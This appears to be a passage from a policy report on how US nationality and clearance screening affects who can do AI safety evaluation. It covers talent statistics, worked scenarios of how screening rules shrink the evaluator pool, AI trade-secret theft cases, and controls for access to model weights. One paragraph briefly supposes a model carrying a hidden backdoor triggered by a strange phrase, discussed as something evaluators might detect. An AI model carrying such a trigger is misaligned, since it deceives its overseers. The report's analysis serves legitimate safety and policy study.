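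People also disagree about how much the United States loses when a scientist leaves. Xie and colleagues mention Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer vision researcher who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports a concern that such scientists take tacit knowledge with them, including a sense of which questions are worth asking.

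Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that these moves may not be "the unmitigated disaster" many imagine, and that media coverage tends to explain why famous scientists leave but not how serious the loss is. This criticism also applies to the evidence in general, because the departure counts give a new PhD the same weight as the head of a major laboratory.

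### Attempts to bring it back

House Republicans have tried several times to revive the programme. In September 2024 the House passed a bill by Gooden to set up a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not act on it. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee used a report attached to its 2026 spending bill to instruct the Justice Department to restore the programme. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that the committee approved the package by 34 votes to 28 that September.

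More than 1,000 researchers and advocates joined a campaign against the instruction, and Congress dropped it in January 2026 (Asian American Scholar Forum, *Community Victory*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House's 2027 spending bill repeats the instruction.

Gooden reintroduced his bill in February 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee approved it by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026. It went onto the House calendar on 15 June, according to Legilist's *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), but the full House has not voted on it. The Senate version has not advanced since February 2025. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

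The U.S. House bill *H.R. 1468* (2025) repeats much of the China Initiative's wording, including the strategy for non-traditional collectors in laboratories and universities. The new programme would expire after six years and have its own budget, which the Justice Department could not normally merge with work on other countries. The department would report to Congress every year on ten subjects, including China's use of AI for espionage and the economic losses from theft. Those subjects do not include the number of failed prosecutions or the effect on researchers, so Congress could revive the programme without learning much more about the harm it causes.

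Some lawyers think the programme has in effect already resumed. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher added that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges. *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports similar views from immigration lawyers and activists. These lawyers and activists are well placed to notice a rise in inquiries, but they mainly meet people who are already in trouble, and there is no public count of inquiries against which to check their impression.

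Pressure for tougher action now extends to AI companies. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

### From university scientists to AI evaluators

Fear of making a mistake on a form is the finding most likely to apply to AI safety researchers. Of the 445 scientists in the forum's survey who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for errors in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. The Energy Department requests similar information in its vetting, so a Chinese-born evaluator who remembers what happened to Tao may decide that a project at a national laboratory isn't worth the risk.

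Engineers and computer scientists, the academics closest to AI, were more likely than mathematicians and physical scientists to be afraid of doing research and to avoid grants. When Xie and colleagues controlled for fear, the difference in grant avoidance disappeared. Clearer rules might therefore help. For example, officials could give applicants a chance to correct an honest omission before treating it as deception.

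The legal danger is smaller at an AI company, because lying to the government can be a crime in itself, while someone who makes a mistake on a company's own questionnaire would normally lose a job or an account. Many safety researchers work for companies or nonprofits and have never applied for a federal grant. They also tend to have less to lose by cutting ties with China than the life scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed, some of whom depended on Chinese laboratories.

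AI researchers are more exposed in another respect. A biologist who loses her NIH grant can look for another funder and keep studying the same protein. If a company refuses an evaluator access to its unreleased model, she can't study that model anywhere else, so the refusal ends her project whether or not she is afraid.

Neither the 10% loss of citations nor the 61% who thought about leaving can therefore be taken as a forecast for AI safety. A direct test would compare how many Chinese-born researchers applied for model access, fellowships and jobs before and after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, and how many the companies accepted. Anthropic and OpenAI could do much of this with their own application records.

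## How the screens change who does safety research

Without the companies' application records, the best way to estimate whom the screens exclude is to apply the rules to existing data on the AI workforce. The estimate varies greatly depending on whether one classifies people by country of birth, education or citizenship.

### Born abroad, educated abroad, or not a citizen

Most screens depend on citizenship or immigration status, while the best-known studies of AI talent classify researchers by where they earned their degrees. For example, an engineer who was born in Shanghai, took all her degrees in Texas and became a US citizen is foreign-born but not foreign-educated, and she can apply for a security clearance. A visa holder who moved from Delhi to Boston for her doctorate is foreign-born, partly foreign-educated and a non-citizen.

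The often-quoted figure that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are "foreign-born or foreign-educated" comes from *Voices of Innovation*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET picked 217 people who had published the most, or had the most influence, while working at American institutions between 2010 and 2021. Fifty came from China and 14 from India. The 70% counts foreign degrees as well as foreign birth, so it could include an American with an Oxford doctorate. It doesn't measure immigration status, and many of the immigrants among the 217 have probably become citizens, since most of the group were late in their careers or retired by 2022.

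Hu's *A magnet for overseas talent, US might lose AI race* cites an older CSET study that found that 59% of employed computer scientists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. This figure covers only birthplace.

The best figures on legal status cover new graduates. In 2024, 57.7% of computing doctorate recipients at US universities held temporary visas and 37.1% were citizens or green-card holders, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science. Across science and engineering, temporary visa holders earned only 38% of doctorates. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) reports that non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022 but only 11% of bachelor's degrees.

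Foreign graduates can leave the country or change immigration status. Jauregui-Volpe reports in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* that of 44,450 visa holders who finished science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 (73%) were still in the United States in 2023. The foreign share of graduates may grow. In a Computing Research Association survey of departments, international applications for computing doctorates rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, while domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419.

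### What the talent trackers counted

Claims about nationality in AI usually rely on *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. The tracker measures education, treating the country where a researcher earned their first degree as their origin. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working in the United States in 2022, 38% had first degrees from China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had first degrees from the United States, up from 31%, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

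The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued the series in September 2026 with data on more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. These authors entered their own career histories on the conference's submission site (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). China was the source of first degrees for 57% of them and the United States for 13%, while 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Among those working in the United States, the Chinese-educated share was 4 percentage points higher than in 2022, which would make it about 42%.

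Anyone looking up these figures may find the wrong ones. MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish no new work on its archived website, but a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* now appears on the same domain. This version includes the claims that 72% of China-educated researchers work in the United States and only 11% remain in China. Just Security repeated the 72% figure.

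Sheehan, who helped write the first tracker, and Zhuang report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) that 56% of China-educated researchers in the original 2019 data were in the United States and 37% were in China. The Carnegie Endowment's figure for those working in China in 2025 is 69%. The 11% may be a misreading, because 11% of all researchers in the 2019 sample, whatever their origin, worked in China. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, also gives 47% for a share that its tracker page puts at 38%. The site's figures are not reliable enough to use.

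Sheehan and Zhuang also found that 87 of the 100 China-educated researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at US institutions at the time were still at US institutions in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. A smaller share of China's graduates now comes to the United States, but most of those already there have stayed. They have had at least six years to get green cards or citizenship, so a screen based on legal status would probably exclude fewer of them than the degree figures suggest.

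None of these counts separates safety researchers from the rest of the field. The eligibility rules of safety fellowships and government institutes show only who may join. The share of citizens may be higher among safety researchers in the United States than among new PhDs, since safety work doesn't always require a doctorate and few people with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees are foreign. But other safety researchers work in London or elsewhere abroad, and no American survey of graduates would show where they are now.

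### A hundred researchers and three rules

Suppose 100 equally good researchers want to join a six-month test of an unreleased American model. The mix below is an assumption, since nobody has counted the real one.

| Group | Researchers | Citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 40, of whom 4 have a current clearance | 0 |
| Green-card holders | 15 | 6 |
| Visa holders in the United States | 25 | 10 |
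| Non-citizens abroad | 20 | 2 |

Half of the 80 people in the United States are citizens. That is a larger share than among new computing PhDs, because some immigrants become citizens and some testers have only a bachelor's degree. The number of clearances, four, is a guess, and so is the assumption that two in five non-citizens in the country come from the four listed countries. Judging by the trackers, that share may be too low. In 2022, about 60% of the NeurIPS authors in the United States who lacked an American first degree had a Chinese one.

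A rule that admits only citizens with a current clearance lets in four people. If the work involves technology that needs a licence for every country, and no licence arrives in time, export law lets in the 55 who are citizens or green-card holders. A rule that bars the four nationalities but exempts green-card holders, as the law on the weapons laboratories does, lets in 88.

Delays then exclude some researchers who qualify. This example assumes that a quarter of the cleared researchers miss the project while waiting for their clearances to transfer, and that a quarter of the non-citizens who get past the nationality bar miss it while officials check them. Citizens and green-card holders face no such wait under export law. The 36 citizens without a clearance can't take part under the clearance rule, because a Top Secret decision takes longer, on average, than the project lasts.

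The final assumption is that one in ten citizens and one in three non-citizens don't want to apply. The non-citizen figure is close to the 34% of Chinese-origin scientists in the Scholar Forum's survey who wanted to avoid federal grants, though applying to test a model may deter people more or less than applying for a grant.

| Rule | Qualify | Left after delay | Take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens with a current clearance | 4 | 3 | 3 |
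| No foreign persons without a licence | 55 | 55 | 46 |
| No citizens of the four countries, except green-card holders | 88 | 76 | 60 |

The nationality bar explicitly excludes 12 people, but the project loses 40, because another 28 run out of time or never apply. Counting only refusals therefore misses most of the rule's effect.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters.

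| Rule | Take part | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 3 | The project waits until every citizen who applies has a decision | Up to 36, minus refusals |
| Clearance | 3 | Ten citizens have clearances instead of four | 7 |
| Export law | 46 | Ten of the citizens are visa holders instead | 37 |
| Export law | 46 | Every green-card holder is willing to apply | 51 |
| Four countries | 60 | Every non-citizen is willing to apply | 72 |
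| Four countries | 60 | Nobody misses the project because of delay | 68 |
| Four countries | 60 | Green-card holders lose their exemption | 57 |

Under the clearance rule, waiting time has the largest effect on how many researchers can take part. If agencies cleared people in advance, up to 12 times as many could take part without any change to the rule. Under the nationality bar, the largest effect comes from unwillingness to apply, which is also the hardest factor to estimate because there is no record of people who never apply.

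The screens also raise the share of citizens, from 40% of the original hundred to 60% of those who take part under the nationality bar and 78% under export law. Of the 18 researchers from the four countries, four would take part under export law and three under the bar, because green card holders need no licence under export law but still have to wait for a check under the bar.

The number of researchers left after screening matters more when a skill is rare. Suppose five of the hundred can tell whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would work, and that this skill is unrelated to nationality or clearance. The chance that at least one of them takes part is about 14% under the clearance rule, 96% under export law and 99% under the bar. If the test needs two such people so that they can check each other, the chances fall to less than 1% under the clearance rule, 76% under export law and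 92% under the bar. In practice, nuclear and chemical weapons experts are more likely than other researchers to have a clearance already, so the clearance rule would exclude fewer of them than this example assumes. The same is probably not true of researchers with a rare skill in interpreting a model's internals.

### The tasks that lose people first

Screening probably removes foreign researchers, especially Chinese citizens without green cards, from weapons tests before other kinds of tests. This is an inference from the rules, since no public count shows who has left which kind of test. Just Security points out that even the more lenient Commerce rules, which have exceptions allowing companies to release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

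Cyber tests with reduced safeguards are the next most affected by screening, because their results may also be controlled. Screening affects other pre-release work mainly by delaying it. It would exclude almost nobody from a study of how a released model flatters its users.

No law singles out research on model internals, but for a closed model it may require the weights, which companies guard more closely than anything else. This research also tends to need people with advanced training in machine learning, and new doctoral graduates are far more likely to be foreign than people with bachelor's degrees. A citizenship rule would therefore probably exclude a larger share of its candidates than of candidates for a team that writes and sends prompts.

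This ranking applies only if officials restrict particular kinds of information. A control on a whole model, like the one in June 2026, blocks harmless research on deception as well as weapons-related tests.

### Contractors and large institutions

Vetting has fixed costs, which a large organisation can spread over more projects than a small nonprofit can. Some work will therefore probably move to contractors and large institutions, although there is little evidence that it has done so.

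RUSI reported in June 2026 that independent evaluators had begun to move closer to national security bodies to develop their methods alongside the government institutes. It did not name the evaluators or say how many there were. They may also have other reasons for the move, such as funding or access to experts.

The Institute for Law & AI would encourage a shift of this kind for emergencies. It proposes "zero-hour" arrangements, which keep outside experts on retainer, and framework contracts that let agencies call on several firms' cleared staff at short notice. Agencies need a long time to set up new framework contracts, so organisations that already have them would probably benefit first. The institute says government AI teams are small and overextended, which leaves much of the work to outside organisations.

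How much expertise this would lose depends on where the experts work. In CSET's sample, 62% of the leading researchers worked at ten universities and companies, with Google and Microsoft employing about a quarter of the whole group. Rules that favour large institutions would still include most of those people. But publication counts are a poor guide to safety work. The Institute for Law & AI lists Redwood Research, a specialised nonprofit, alongside the much larger MITRE and RAND among the organisations with essential expertise. If small groups drop out, the field may lose methods that no larger group uses.

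### Evaluators outside the United States

According to the Carnegie Endowment, 66% of elite AI researchers work outside the United States. Most of them are in China, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models anyway. The other 25% of elite researchers work in the remaining countries, including American allies such as Britain and South Korea. This group has the most to lose from a rule that treats all foreigners alike.

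Their losses so far are two reported events, the June order and the September request about Britain's AI Security Institute, rather than a measured trend. Both interruptions were short, but it is hard to plan a long study that another government can end without notice. An evaluator comparing each new model with the last may also lose the comparison by missing a single release.

RUSI expects such episodes to strengthen demand for models that other countries control themselves. It cites a British coalition, including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If the coalition succeeds, British evaluators would have a model that Washington couldn't withdraw. They would still need American permission to test unreleased versions of Claude or GPT, where many of the risks they study would first appear.

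A larger role for foreign evaluators could also help the United States. If a citizenship rule keeps an Indian researcher out of an American test, Britain's institute can hire her to work on a similar one in London, as long as it has access to the model. The 17-day cut-off in September removed this alternative as well.

### Whether cleared researchers criticise less freely

A researcher whose job requires a clearance has more to lose from a dispute with the government than one whose job doesn't. If she loses the clearance, she can't just move to another employer that requires one. She might therefore avoid criticising an official test in public, even if nobody has told her to stay quiet. This is an inference from incentives, and the size of the effect can't be known without comparing researchers with and without clearances.

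Secrecy could weaken a cleared researcher's criticism even if she is willing to speak out. If she thinks a classified benchmark misses an important type of cyberattack, she may say publicly that the benchmark is inadequate, but she can't give the example that would prove it. Colleagues without clearance would have to accept or dismiss her claim without being able to check it.

RUSI warns that giving the government early access can bring a developer commercial advantages, and that a company negotiating alone has little power to resist pressure. Evaluators who depend on government contracts could be in the same position.

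Researchers without a clearance aren't necessarily independent either. An outside evaluator whose access depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass the developer. Someone who gets access to the same model through a government body has less reason to please the company, and a cleared critic has seen evidence that outsiders can only guess at. The best protection is probably a mix of researchers who depend on different gatekeepers. A rule that sends all sensitive testing through one agency would reduce that mix, even if everyone were honest.

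Researchers could look for the effect by comparing evaluators' public reports from before and after the evaluators took on classified contracts. Fewer critical findings afterward would be a warning sign, though the evaluators might have moved them into classified reports.

### Turning to open-weight models

Researchers who can't get access to a closed model can study one whose weights are public. Some probably do, but the available evidence is about countries and companies, and doesn't show that any safety researcher changed topic because a company or government had excluded them. RUSI argues that restrictions push other governments towards open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups also build on Chinese open models, often because of their performance and cost.

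A closer parallel is the life scientists interviewed after the NIH investigations, some of whom changed their research topics when they lost access to Chinese partners. An AI researcher can change topics more easily because she can download a model the same day and needs only a sufficiently powerful computer.

For some questions, a researcher who works on open models may do better work, because she has the weights and others can repeat her experiments. RUSI complains that public debate pays too much attention to closed models, so more work on open ones could correct an imbalance. Many people use open models, and their developers can't withdraw downloaded copies.

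Switching to open models most limits research on the most capable systems. RUSI says open models have come close to the frontier on cyber benchmarks, but closed models are still better at the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit software. A researcher who studies only open models also can't test the private safeguards around Claude or GPT, or find a flaw in a model before the company releases it. If foreign researchers switch to open models more often than Americans do, the field could divide by nationality, with U.S. citizens testing the newest closed models and everyone else testing models some months older.

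Yang Zhilin's career shows how the two groups remain connected. He was one of the ten China-educated researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, he founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models. American screening can't prevent Chinese researchers from using them.

### A few people with deep access

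The best argument for a small vetted pool is that its members may get more access to the models. A company that won't give its weights to 60 strangers might give them to three people it trusts. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable grounds for matching access to vetting, including letting vetted experts use more advanced models with and without safeguards. OpenAI already does something like this for cybersecurity, where approved users get fewer refusals.

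Whether it is worth trading many testers who send prompts for a few with deep access depends on what they are looking for. Suppose each of 60 researchers has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw by sending prompts. If their chances are independent, the group has a 95% chance of finding it. Three researchers with deep access would each need about a 64% chance of finding it to match that.

Three people who can read a model's internals seem unlikely to match 60 people sending prompts at finding a jailbreak. Finding one often depends on trying many different ideas, and a larger group with varied languages and backgrounds will probably think of more. But if the model has a hidden backdoor that responds only to one strange phrase, the 60 could send prompts for months without finding it, while the three might notice that something is wrong. Many testers can also share the same blind spot, which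 would lower the larger group's chance of success below 95%.

The argument also assumes that vetting leads to deeper access, but a clearance alone doesn't guarantee that. A researcher could spend eight months getting one and still have no more access to the model than a paying customer. RUSI reports that even in company programmes, some security researchers have said they don't understand what kind of access they were given.

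A developer could let a large group of researchers send prompts to a nearly finished model and give the weights only to a few who have passed stricter checks. In a group of 60, for example, three researchers with access to the weights could investigate what the other 57 had found, and the developer would need to apply the stricter checks only to those three.

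## How much security nationality screening buys

A developer that gives model weights to a few outsiders wants to know that none of them will steal the weights. Nationality is easy to check, but it is only a clue to what someone intends. The value of screening by nationality depends on how much more common thieves are among people from the listed countries than among other people, how much harm a theft would do, and whether other controls would stop the thief anyway.

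### The case for screening

The argument for treating Chinese citizens differently starts with the Chinese state's power over them. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Paul Dabbar told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in February 2025 that Chinese citizens must hand over all information when the state directs them to. Article 7 is vaguer than that, and the law also requires intelligence agencies to respect individuals' rights. But a citizen who refused a request could hardly count on a Chinese court to protect her.

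Pressure on relatives may matter more than any legal duty. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The organizers had flown his elderly father to the United States to persuade him. They wanted the man rather than his employer's secrets, but the same methods could work on an engineer.

China also recruits people without threatening them. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, invited experts from aviation companies to China to give paid talks, and in 2021 an American jury convicted him of plotting to steal engine technology from GE Aviation. Anna Puglisi, the former counterintelligence officer, told the senators that China uses scientists, business people and students to collect technology, while American safeguards are mostly designed for traditional spies and illegal acts.

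The case is stronger for model weights, because nobody can recall a copied file and a lawsuit afterwards may not help much. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a company may know exactly which files an employee took and still be unable to show that a rival used them to build a model. A company that can't undo a theft or prove its effects has good reason to refuse access to anyone it doubts.

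Citizenship is an imperfect guide to this kind of pressure, though. A rule based on citizenship would admit a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai and exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California.

### Two AI cases

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the prosecution's case. Google restricted its most sensitive files to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding. From May 2022 he copied confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Over the next year he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. The indictment does not accuse him of taking model weights.

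Google logged file transfers and had a system to detect leaks, but it didn't catch these uploads at the time. In December 2023 it noticed a later upload and accepted Ding's signed statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own Chinese company. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days when Ding was in China.

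In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

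On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

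The acquittal weakens the case as evidence of spying directed by Beijing, but supporters of screening can reply that Google's technology could have reached China whether or not the government had asked for it. Ding had drafted an application to a Shanghai talent programme, promising to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. Such programmes can attract volunteers without an intelligence officer contacting them.

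The second case involves Xuechen Li, who was one of about 20 engineers on xAI's initial team and had access to components across all of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li copied trade secrets from his work laptop on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. The company says he renamed and compressed the files, deleted his system logs, and later admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present.

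xAI found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. That was 17 days after the alleged theft and 10 days after Li's last day at work. The discovery still limited the damage. A judge issued a restraining order in September that kept Li from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer.

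xAI also sued OpenAI, and that case ended on 15 June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) says the judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have. The separate suit against Li has a different status. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported a criminal investigation as well, and it is unclear whether either has gone further.

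Li is a Chinese citizen who says he is a permanent resident of Canada, so the Commerce and Energy Departments might classify him differently. xAI accused Li of taking its material to OpenAI, an American company, so Chinese pressure doesn't explain the case. xAI accused a second former employee, Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code there too.

### Insiders with passports and clearances

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an early example of nationality being a poor guide to loyalty. Senator Martin Heinrich reminded the February 2025 hearing that two of the project's leading physicists, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, came from countries at war with the United States. Those who spied on the project for the Soviet Union included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

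More recent insiders would also have passed a citizenship check:

- Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, downloaded about 14,000 files on self-driving cars before leaving Google in 2016. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021.
- Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in 2024. His superiors had already caught him reading intelligence that his job didn't require.
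- Korbein Schultz, an American army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance, sold military documents to a contact he believed was in Hong Kong. He received seven years in 2025.

A list of hostile countries would also have missed the Israeli citizen in Arizona who pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*). People who steal for the Chinese state aren't always Chinese citizens either. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a naturalised American, and Robert Maegerle, a former DuPont engineer, over the sale to companies controlled by the Chinese government of DuPont's method for making white pigment. The Justice Department also charged one of the alleged buyers, the state-owned Pangang Group, but dropped that case for good in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old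 Economic Espionage Case*.

The table gives a judgement, based on the known facts, of whether each control would have stopped each case. The judgements for Li assume that xAI's allegations are true.

| Person | Access | Nationality rule | Clearance requirement | Access logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | AI chip designs and data-centre software | Yes, if it covered all Chinese citizens; uncertain if it exempted green-card holders | Yes, because it excludes non-citizens | Google had logs but didn't spot the uploads for 19 months |
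| Li | Components across xAI's technology | Only if it ignored his Canadian residence | Yes, because it excludes non-citizens | Revealed the copying after 17 days, too late to prevent it |
| Levandowski | Self-driving car files | No | Probably not | Only with an alert for unusually large downloads |
| Teixeira | Classified intelligence | No | No, he had one | Perhaps, if his superiors had acted on earlier warnings |
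| Schultz | Military documents | No | No, he had one | Perhaps |

Requiring a clearance would have stopped Ding and Li only because non-citizens can't get one. The background investigation would probably have found little against Ding in 2019, three years before his first known job offer from China. Continuous checks would have had a better chance of catching him, since he spent almost five months in China from October 2022, but he had already begun copying files by then.

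### What the espionage counts show

These cases can show that a screen would miss some thieves, but not how many. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, made one of the broadest attempts to count spies in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). He identified 1,485 people who had spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019, about 60% of them born abroad. In an average year, 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was an identified spy, compared with 1 in 13.1 million people born in the country, so the foreign-born rate was about six times as high.

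That ratio is hard to apply to AI researchers. Nowrasteh compared spies with the general population, most of whom have no secrets to steal, and immigrants are much more common in technical jobs than in the general population. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who has access to secrets. The count also includes offences related to spying and omits anyone who was never caught.

The screen's value depends heavily on which figure is used. Suppose 59% of a company's applicants were born abroad, the same share as among American computer scientists with doctorates. If foreign-born applicants are six times as likely to steal, a screen for foreign birth flags about 90% of the thieves, but also 59% of all applicants. If 60% of the thieves are foreign-born, as in Nowrasteh's raw count, the screen is hardly better than flagging the same number of applicants at random.

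Another count suggests how much theft staff screening could prevent at most. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Nearly half involved hacking, much of which needs no insider. In about a tenth, the people involved were not Chinese, and were usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. The list covers only China, so it can't show whether Chinese citizens steal more often than others. Reporters may also pay more attention to China than to other countries.

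Prosecutions may also distort the figures. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim examined court records for 276 people charged under the Act between 1996 and 2020, inferring ethnicity mainly from names. Convicted defendants with Asian names received sentences about twice as long, on average, as those with Western names. Kim also estimated that as many as one in three Asian defendants may have been falsely accused, because they were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime.

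Kim's findings are a reason for concern, but they do not prove discrimination. The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, published his study and has an interest in the question. A person's name may not match their ancestry if they were adopted or took a spouse's name. A failed prosecution doesn't prove innocence, and a longer sentence may reflect a more valuable secret. Federal sentencing guidelines also recommend longer sentences when a thief meant to send a trade secret abroad, which would increase sentences in cases linked to China whatever the defendant's ethnicity.

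Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, raised a similar concern in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June 2026 he nevertheless rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. If prosecutors look harder at people with Chinese ties, they will find a larger share of Chinese-born thieves than of other thieves, and counts of known thieves will overstate how well nationality predicts theft.

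### Five thieves among 10,000 applicants

Even a good predictor flags mostly honest people when thieves are rare. Suppose 10,000 researchers apply for access and five intend to steal. A screen that flags 90% of the thieves and 20% of everyone else would flag about 2,000 honest researchers and four or five thieves.

| | Thieves | Honest researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 1,999 | About 2,000 |
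| Not flagged | 0.5 | 7,996 | About 8,000 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The screen flags about 2,000 people, of whom four or five on average are thieves. A flagged person has about a 1 in 445 chance of being a thief, compared with 1 in 16,000 for someone the screen clears. The screen is therefore informative, although more than 99% of the people it flags are honest.

Whether to refuse everyone flagged depends on what a theft would cost. The amounts in the next table are also assumptions, including a loss of $200,000 from turning away an honest researcher for a study of the weights and $50,000 for a study that only needs queries.

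| | Copy of the weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one theft | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Average damage prevented by refusing one flagged person | $2.2 million | $2,200 |
| Average cost of refusing one flagged person | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Damage per theft at which refusal breaks even | $89 million | $22 million |

Refusing access to weights prevents about 11 times as much damage as it causes, while refusing access to queries causes about 22 times as much as it prevents. The result for queries would be even worse if the model were already released, because a thief the company refused could open an ordinary account. Queries to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards fall somewhere between weights and ordinary queries, depending on how much harm the answers could do.

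The example favours screening by assuming that a refused thief gives up. A foreign intelligence service that knows the rule can recruit someone who passes it, perhaps an American with debts. If it always found a replacement, the screen would exclude 1,999 honest researchers and prevent no thefts. But recruiting someone with the right access takes time, so screening probably prevents some thefts, though fewer than the example implies.

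The cost of refusal could also be much higher than $200,000, because one of the researchers turned away might have found a flaw that would otherwise have caused a disaster. Preventing four or five thefts at $1 billion each is worth about $4.5 billion, so missing one flaw that caused $4.5 billion in damage would cancel the whole benefit.

A company could investigate the people it flags instead of refusing them. Investigating all of them would cost $10 million, compared with $400 million for refusing them, assuming roughly $5,000 per investigation, which is about what an agency pays for a first Top Secret clearance. An investigation takes time and will miss some thieves, but it lets most of the honest researchers in. If a company uses nationality at all, it would do better to treat it as one reason to look more closely at someone who wants access to the weights.

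### Controls that apply to everyone

A company can also make theft harder for whoever gets in. Hurel and colleagues recommend designing access on the assumption that someone will eventually break in. The main controls that do this protect against different things, and each makes some research harder.

| Control | What it prevents | What it can miss | Research it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised secure room | Copying weights to a researcher's own equipment | What a researcher remembers | Large automated experiments and work with distant colleagues |
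| Remote research environment | Direct access to the file containing the weights | Reconstruction of the model from its outputs | Methods that the available tools don't support |
| Logging with prompt review | Slow or repeated theft | A single fast copy | Tests that evaluators want to keep secret from the developer |
| Two-person rule | Theft by one person acting alone | Collusion, or a careless partner | Work by small teams, and quick repeated experiments |
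| Time-limited credentials | Use of an old account after a project ends | Theft during the project | Long studies and later attempts to repeat a result |

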